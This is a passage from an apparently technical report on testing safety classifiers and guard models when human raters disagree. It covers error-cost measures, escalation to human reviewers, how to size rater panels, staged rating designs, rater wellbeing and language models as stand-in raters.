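The change prevented 17 false alarms and added eight misses. It was worthwhile if a miss is less than 17/8, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, as assumed above, the original version was better. Nobody checked the prompts that every classifier had passed, so the total number of misses is unknown, but we can compare the versions using only the difference in their misses. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, the share that the classifier caught fell from 70% to 56%.

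### Normalized excess cost

The calculations so far make the cost of an error depend on its type. Kang and Mussmann make it depend on how lopsided the vote was. If ten raters agree, getting the item wrong is a clear failure, but if they split 6–4, either label is defensible. For votes, the cost of an error is:

cost = |ln((unsafe votes + 1) / (safe votes + 1))|

Adding 1 to each count keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous. An even split costs nothing, whichever label the classifier gives. The score is the share of the total possible cost that the classifier incurs:

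normalized excess cost = cost of the misclassified items / cost of all items

In the invented test set, the costs of an error are 2.40, 0.34, 0.69 and 2.40, which add up to 5.83. A makes no errors against the majority and scores 0%. B's error on response 3 gives it 0.69/5.83, or about 12%, compared with an ordinary error rate of 25%. The gap between A and B is therefore smaller than it is under accuracy, but A still ranks first, whereas B ranks first under asymmetric costs.

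Kang and Mussmann tested the score on 1.8 million online comments that several people had rated for toxicity. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3% but an excess cost of 1.8%, so its errors were mainly on contested comments. A fine-tuned language model reduced the error rate to 4.7% but had the same excess cost.

The 1.8% excess cost is less impressive than it looks, because unanimously harmless comments get most of the weight in the measure. One training method in the study failed so badly that the classifier gave almost every comment the same label, and its excess cost was about 97%. That label must have been "toxic", since toxic comments are too rare to account for so much of the cost. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have an excess cost of only about 3%.

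The score also depends on the formula for the cost. Using the entropy of the votes, another measure of how evenly they split, halved the simple classifier's excess cost to 0.9%. Across the study's datasets, ranking classifiers by normalized excess cost gave nearly the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. On the toxicity data, the ranking by excess cost was unrelated to the ranking by F2, a version of F1 that penalises misses more heavily. A developer who worries about misses could therefore choose a poor guard model by relying on excess cost alone.

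Kang and Mussmann also tried using the costs in training, for example by giving high-cost items more weight, showing them to the model more often or discarding low-cost items. No method consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets. Weighting left the excess cost at 1.8% for toxicity, reduced it from 4.2% to 3.6% for photographs of injured turkeys, and raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for photographs of plants. The researchers suspect that weighting helps only when a model can predict the costs from the input. It did help on artificial data built to make that prediction possible.

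The two rankings of A and B conflict because they use different costs. Kang and Mussmann allow testers to replace or supplement the vote-based costs with external ones, such as legal liability. With a miss costing 4 and a false alarm 1, the expected saving from flagging an item instead of passing it is:

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

For the four responses, this gives 4, 2, 0.5 and −1. The best decision is to flag the first three and pass the fourth. A wrong decision on a response costs the absolute value of its number, so getting all four wrong would cost 7.5. A's only error is now passing response 3, which costs 0.5.

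| Score (lower is better) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate against the majority | 0% | 25% |
| Normalized excess cost, from votes | 0% | 12% |
| Normalized excess cost, with a miss costing four times a false alarm | 7% | 0% |
| Total expected cost | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The vote-based version suits questions where the majority should decide and neither error is worse, such as counting refusals in a research study, where wrongly counting a borderline answer as a refusal does about as much damage as wrongly leaving it out. It also helps developers find obvious defects. The version that weights misses and false alarms separately is better for a guard model that blocks content, because a split vote on a possibly dangerous response does not justify treating a miss as minor.

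Kang and Mussmann warn that penalising errors less on contested items could excuse poor performance on content about marginalised groups if few raters belong to those groups. They recommend checking whether low agreement among raters is concentrated on such content.

### Choosing what to escalate

Escalation gives a guard model a third option besides flagging and passing. If it has a fixed cost and the human reviewer settles the matter, it is worthwhile when it costs less than the better automatic decision:

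C(escalation) < min(p × C(miss), (1 − p) × C(false alarm))

Suppose escalation costs 0.5 in the invented test set. The better automatic decision costs 0.4 for response 2 and 0.7 for response 3, so only response 3 is worth escalating, even though the raters were more evenly split over response 2. When misses cost much more than false alarms, the guard model can block a response that has an even chance of being harmful, and the hardest decisions are those near the threshold, which is 0.2 here.

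Yadav studied this difference with 142,658 online comments. People wrote the comments, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI output. The data include the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and Yadav deliberately included many contested comments. The main classifier was an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and cost about $0.000025 per comment. In a comparison on 56 comments, only one of 14 leading language models was significantly more accurate than this classifier.

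Yadav asked the classifier ten yes/no questions about each comment and derived two measures of uncertainty. One was the classifier's confidence, or how far its probability of "toxic" was from 0.5. The other was its average uncertainty about six types of toxicity, such as threats and insults.

The classifier's confidence had almost no relation to human disagreement. The classifier gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 30% of the raters called it toxic. Low confidence had a ROC AUC of 0.46 for finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most, slightly worse than chance. The signal from the six questions did much better, with a ROC AUC of 0.75.

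The order was reversed when the goal was to reduce costs. Yadav set the cost of a miss at 5, a false alarm at 1 and an escalation at 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1/6, or 0.167. The table summarizes the cost over all possible amounts of escalation.

| How comments were chosen for escalation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the vote shares | 0.417 |
| Low confidence | 0.504 |
| Indecision on the six questions | 0.542 |
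| At random | 0.546 |

Using low confidence to choose which comments to escalate achieved about a third of the possible saving, and using the signal that was good at finding disagreement achieved almost none. With these costs, escalation lowers the cost only for comments with a vote share between 0.1 and 0.5. At an even split, removing the comment automatically costs the same as asking a reviewer.

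Yadav shows that escalating the model's least confident answers worked largely by coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a stated probability of 0.5 corresponded to an average vote share of 0.24, fairly close to the threshold of 0.167. Its least confident answers were therefore near the threshold, where decisions were hardest. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating comments near 0.5 gave a cost of 0.554, worse than escalating at random. Escalating the comments with the highest expected cost gave 0.505, which was as good as the original signal and didn't depend on coincidence.

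Yadav repeated the test with 15 combinations of costs. Low confidence won in 12 and lost only when a miss cost twice as much as a false alarm. The test still treats the vote share as the probability of harm and assumes that reviewers always settle the case at a fixed cost. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the six questions also lost their advantage in finding disagreement, with an ROC AUC of 0.52.

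The study also compared five guard models on 435 of the comments, half of which a majority of raters had called toxic. The models' ROC AUC ranged from 0.57 for Llama Guard 3, barely above chance, to 0.83 for the smaller of two ShieldGemma models. WildGuard scored 0.72. Specialised toxicity classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.97, though most had been trained on the same collection of comments. One of them, Google's Perspective, will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

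According to Yadav, guard models score low here because developers build them to catch clear policy violations, while these labels record degrees of rudeness. A guard model may be right to pass a rude comment that its policy allows. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that guard models fail at their own task, but they are a good reason to test one before using it to rank borderline content.

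### Disagreement among AI agents as a trigger

A developer who aims to involve people in disputes over values may want to escalate contested items even if this doesn't reduce the expected cost. Asking a panel of people about every item would be too expensive, so Wawer and Chudziak tested whether disagreement among AI agents could predict disagreement among people (*Knowing When to Escalate*, 2026).

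The researchers gave the same language model five sets of instructions, which told it to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of the five agents decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The researchers measured how similar the explanations were. They expected people to disagree most about posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, since the agents would then have considered the same things but weighed them differently.

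The test used 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset, again written by people. The method had a ROC AUC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59 for finding the quarter of items with the most human disagreement. The best method that used neither the combined pattern nor human training data reached 0.68 and 0.51. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions, so it depended on their different perspectives.

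The detailed results only partly support the theory. Human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 when the agents gave similar reasons for different decisions and 0.73 when both their reasons and their decisions differed. When at least four of the five agents reached the same decision, people disagreed more if the agents' reasons were similar (0.59) than if they were different (0.34). In theory, the items with similar reasons should have been the safest to automate, though there were only 41 of them.

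At least two agents disagreed with the other three on 762 of the 1,000 items, so escalating every such split would overwhelm reviewers. Wawer and Chudziak's method narrows down which splits to escalate, but they acknowledge that it can't distinguish a conflict of values from missing context or careless rating. The method also requires five model responses per item.

Cooper and colleagues instead use disagreement among models to identify decisions that depend on chance variation in training, which may have nothing to do with whether people disagree. They train many versions of a classifier on resampled data and let the system abstain when the versions disagree. In their test on a dataset about reoffending, the versions split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the predictions.

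None of these experiments measured what happened after escalation. Wawer and Chudziak call for a trial that records how well human reviewers decide and how long they take. Such a trial could also test the cost formula's assumption that a reviewer will settle a case that divided a panel.

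## How many raters and how many items a test needs

A decision threshold of 20% is useful only if the tester can tell whether a response's vote share is above or below it. A panel's vote share estimates the share in the population the raters represent, and small panels estimate it badly. But with a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items.

### The sampling error of a vote share

Suppose a share p of the population would call a response unsafe, and K randomly chosen raters vote on it. The standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the panel's vote share and p, is:

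standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / K)

If the share p is 0.3, its standard error is 0.26 with three raters, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with 84. With three raters, the error is almost as large as the share. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

Small panels often miss minority objections. If 20% of people would vote "unsafe", a panel of three raters has no "unsafe" votes 51% of the time (0.8³), and a panel of ten has none 11% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one such vote needs 14 raters.

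The next table gives the chance that a panel puts a response on the wrong side of the threshold.

| True share of "unsafe" | Rule for labelling a response unsafe | 3 raters | 10 raters | 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 20% of votes | 27% | 26% | 4% |
| 30% | at least 20% of votes | 34% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | more than half | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 30% | more than half | 22% | 5% | under 1% |

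Low thresholds therefore need larger panels than majority labels do. A true share of 10% is far from one half but close to 20%, so one or two votes can change the label under a 20% threshold. Going from three raters to ten barely helps in the first row, because a panel of ten meets the threshold with two votes (20%) and a panel of three meets it with one (33%).

Adding raters doesn't remove their slips. At the rate estimated earlier, about 15% of the votes on a plainly safe response would be "unsafe". The 5% threshold in the earlier example of dangerous medical advice is below that level, so a simple vote count isn't enough to apply it. An expert would help more there than another 50 raters.

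### When one rating per item is enough

A test's score also depends on which items happen to be in it. For an average over N items with K raters each, and different raters for every item, the two sources of error add up:

variance = (variance between items) / N + (variance between votes on the same item) / (N × K)

A fixed budget sets the total number of ratings, N × K, so the last term stays the same however the tester divides the ratings among items. The other term shrinks as the number of items grows. So for any score that is a plain average of votes, such as expected agreement, the best use of the money is to collect one rating on each of many items.

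Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for the same money, single ratings of more items are better than majority votes on fewer items for finding out which of two yes/no classifiers matches the population's majority more often. This is true even though a vote of three raters is more accurate than a single rating. Suppose each rater gives the majority label with a probability of 80%. With single ratings, the better classifier's measured lead is on average 60% of its true lead. With a vote of three, it is 79%, or 1.32 times as large. But spending the same money on single ratings of three times as many items makes the lead stand out √3, or about 1.73, times as clearly from chance variation. A vote of three never makes the measured lead more than 1.5 times as large, whatever the raters' accuracy.

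The proof covers large budgets, and a computer search through almost five billion combinations of settings found no exception among smaller ones. The rule can fail if the raters' errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if the items themselves are expensive. Items for safety tests often are, because someone has to invent prompts that draw borderline answers from a chatbot. If an item costs c times as much as a rating, the formula above gives:

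best K = √(c × variance between votes / variance between items)

If the variance is 0.15 between votes and 0.04 between items, and an item costs as much as ten ratings, the best panel has about six raters. These variances are invented but plausible.

Single ratings also worked better in a large study of machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected almost 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three translators per document. They used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and checked how often a repeat study preserved all the significant differences between translation systems. Results were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2.

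Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average quality, so they did not need to know how people's judgments of any one translation differed. Their raters were also experts following detailed guidelines. The study had only three ratings per document, so it could not test panels of ten or more. It therefore doesn't contradict research that recommends large panels for measuring disagreement.

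### The *Forest vs Tree* simulations

When the score is the absolute error from each item's vote share, using one rating per item favours overconfident forecasts, as shown earlier. Adding thousands of items would not correct the ranking, but adding raters per item can. If the true share is 0.3, a forecast of 0 has an average error of 0.30 whatever the panel size, while the average error of a forecast of 0.3 falls from 0.42 with one rater to 0.21 with three and 0.11 with ten.

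Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this tradeoff in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They used 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity, 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, 2,000 tweets about jobs, and the DICES conversations. Few real items have hundreds of ratings, so the researchers fitted statistical distributions to the data and generated artificial ratings from them.

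The simulator creates a human panel and two models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the people, and model B draws from a slightly distorted copy of it. The researchers varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the panel from one rater to 500, and checked when a test could distinguish A from B with statistical significance. The table shows the smallest budget they found to be enough, with the panel size that gave the clearest result. Total variation is half the Manhattan distance, so with two labels it equals the absolute error.

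| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets (first question) | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |

For a fixed number of ratings, larger panels make accuracy worse at distinguishing model A from model B. The majority label becomes more predictable, which raises both models' scores and narrows A's lead. The test also has fewer items, so chance affects the result more. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 56% of the time with 25.

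Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* why measures that look similar can need different numbers of raters and items. If a tester compares classifiers A and B by counting the items on which A is closer to the human ratings, A wins an item where B's error is 0.12 whether its own error is 0.10 or 0.11. Small changes in the vote share rarely affect the count, so adding items helps more than adding raters. If the tester averages the errors instead, every such change affects the score, and adding raters helps by making the score more stable.

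Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that testers who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

That budget covers very few items. The best design for total variation on DICES uses 500 ratings in total, with 80 raters per item, which leaves six conversations. Six conversations may reveal a difference between two simulated models, but they can't cover violence, self-harm, medical advice and hate speech. Even with ten raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only 100 responses. If 5% of those are unsafe, the tester has to judge a guard model's misses from five examples.

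The advantage of large panels is also less clear than the table suggests. In the simulations with 2,500 ratings, total variation favoured A 86% of the time with one rater per item, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. On DICES, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with seven raters per item, not 80. The simulated models also answer each item once per rater, so adding raters improves the measurement of the models as well as the people. A guard model that returns a stable probability doesn't need repeated answers, so testing it may take fewer raters.

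The number of ratings needed also depends on how much the models differ. Homan and colleagues found that even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item (25,000 ratings in total) when the metric was absolute error, probably because their simulated models differed less.

### Raters who judge many items

Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, one strict rater may judge hundreds of items and push all their vote shares up. With R different raters, each with their own level of strictness, the earlier formula gains a term:

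variance = (between items) / N + (between raters) / R + (remaining variance) / (N × K)

Suppose the variance is 0.04 between responses, 0.01 between raters and 0.14 for the residual, and ten raters judge each of 100 responses. If the same ten raters judge every response, the standard error of the average vote share is 0.039. If 100 raters judge ten responses each, it falls to 0.025 with the same number of ratings. The standard error therefore depends on the total number of raters as well as the number per response.

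Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real raters together with their answers. On DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, keeping track of which rater gave each answer raised the best panel size for absolute error from 40 raters to 100. Because the budget was fixed at 1,000 ratings, this cut the number of conversations in the test from 25 to ten. The largest panel they tried had 100 raters, so the best size could be higher.

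On DICES, measuring accuracy against the majority required 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, although *Forest vs Tree* had recommended one rater per item. On the toxicity data, one rater was still best. This difference may arise because each toxic comment had only five raters to resample. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its results looked more like those for the toxic comments. The advice to use single ratings for majority accuracy is therefore less secure for subjective safety questions than suggested by Dorner and Hardt's proof, which assumes that different raters are drawn independently for every item.

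The number of ratings needed also rose quickly when the models were harder to tell apart. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of model B's answers instead of 30%, absolute error on DICES needed 2,500 ratings to reach significance, and accuracy did not reach it even with 50,000.

### Adding raters in stages

A tester who needs both many items and accurate vote shares can start with a few raters on every item and add more where they are most useful, such as on contested or severe items. Severe items call for low thresholds, which need larger panels.

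Adding raters only to contested items distorts the results, however. Suppose a test has 1,000 responses, and 20% of the population would call each of them unsafe. With three raters per response, the expected outcome is that 512 get no "unsafe" votes, 480 get a split vote, and eight get three "unsafe" votes. The tester then adds seven raters to each split response. The first three votes on those responses were 40% "unsafe" on average, and the new votes bring that down to 26%. But the tester never revisits the 512 responses with a recorded share of zero. The average over the whole test is now:

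(480 × 0.26 + 512 × 0 + 8 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.13

The true average is 0.20, and the first three votes alone would have given that figure. The extra votes corrected the shares that were too high but left most of those that were too low unchanged.

To remove the bias, the tester also adds seven raters to a random sample of the unanimous responses, say one in ten, and counts each sampled response ten times. With all ten votes, responses that started with no "unsafe" votes average 14%, and those that started with three average 44%. The weighted average is then correct:

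(480 × 0.26 + 512 × 0.14 + 8 × 0.44) / 1,000 = 0.20

This design needs about 6,700 ratings, compared with 10,000 for ten raters on every response. It also adds noise, because one surprising response in the sample counts as ten. A tester can reduce the noise by sampling more of the unanimous responses.

*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) analyses a related two-stage design. New labels help most on items where earlier labels and a model's prediction leave the most uncertainty. A poor guess about which items those are makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every item has some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance.

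A sample designed for one question may work poorly for another. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses AI readers to help decide which administrative texts people should review. It compares the best allocation for one overall total with an allocation that limits the loss of precision on the worst of six questions. The second allocation is slightly less precise on the total. Someone testing a guard model could accept the same trade-off to get usable results for each category of harm.

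The benefit of the second stage depends on the material. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) tested how well some raters' votes on emotion labels predicted another's in three conversation datasets. A second extra vote improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first. A related task was to predict how raters would label the next line. There, adding votes to selected lines worked better than spreading them evenly on two datasets but not on the third.

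### The burden on raters

Adding raters also exposes more people to material that can distress them, as raters' comments in the study of AI-generated images showed. The 123 DICES raters each judged 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, for a total of 43,050 readings. If a test contains 50 graphic descriptions of violence or abuse, moving from three raters to 20 raises the number of exposures from 150 to 1,000.

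Staged designs can increase or reduce raters' exposure to harmful content. Sending every severe item to a large panel exposes more people to the worst content. If the first raters agree that a response is unsafe and the written policy is clear, severity alone is a poor reason to collect more votes. A small random sample of such items is enough to check the correction for bias, and an expert can decide questions of fact.

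Spreading the work over more people reduces each person's exposure and, by the last formula, also makes the estimate more precise. Testers can warn raters about the content, let them skip whole categories without losing pay, and limit how much disturbing material anyone sees in a day. But skipping can make the panel less representative of the population, because people who avoid items about self-harm may include those with personal experience of it. Testers should report how many raters skipped each category.

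### Language models as substitute raters

Using language models instead of people would avoid both the cost and the distress. The best direct evidence on how many people they could replace comes from Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*. They had 32 language models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and compared the models' vote shares with those of at least 50 people per comment. The squared error of a human vote share falls in proportion to the number of raters, so the researchers could convert the models' error into an equivalent number of people:

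equivalent raters = expected squared error of one random person / squared error of the model panel

The panel was worth about 1.5 people. On three tasks that asked people and models to draw inferences from sentences, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. By the formula at the start of this section, a panel worth 1.5 people has a typical error of 0.37 when the true share is 0.3, which is too large for almost any threshold.

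Adding more models would hardly help, because they tend to differ from human opinion in the same direction. On the inference tasks, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 people. A panel's composition matters more than its size. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate with less accurate but more independent ones brought the vote shares closer to people's. Each model in the study gave a single label per item, so the figures do not measure how well models would estimate the vote share directly.

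*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, also reports that language models' judgments understate human disagreement, and that attempts to fix this with step-by-step reasoning have had mixed results. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched the spread of people's, to a degree that varied by model. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person is also a doubtful way to fill gaps in a panel. According to *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), such simulations often have little basis in how real raters behaved and can rely on stereotypes.

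A model can still help choose items for the second stage, which is easier than replacing the votes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separates the two abilities. If 20% of people would vote "unsafe" and the model predicts 80%, the prediction has the majority wrong and is useless as a vote share, but it has the amount of disagreement exactly right and would correctly mark the item as moderately contested.

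Using a model's labels can also reduce the number of human ratings needed when the tester only needs an average. Suppose a model labels 12% of 10,000 responses unsafe. On a random sample of 500, it labels 11% unsafe, while the average share of human votes for "unsafe" is 15%. The model is four points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 16%. The correction works even if the model is biased, and the better the model tracks people's votes, the fewer human ratings the tester needs. The correction does not give a reliable vote share for any single response.

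A tester who uses several models must also decide what to do with the weaker ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that it was usually better to use a limited set of human labels to correct the scores of all the models than to pick out the most accurate ones.
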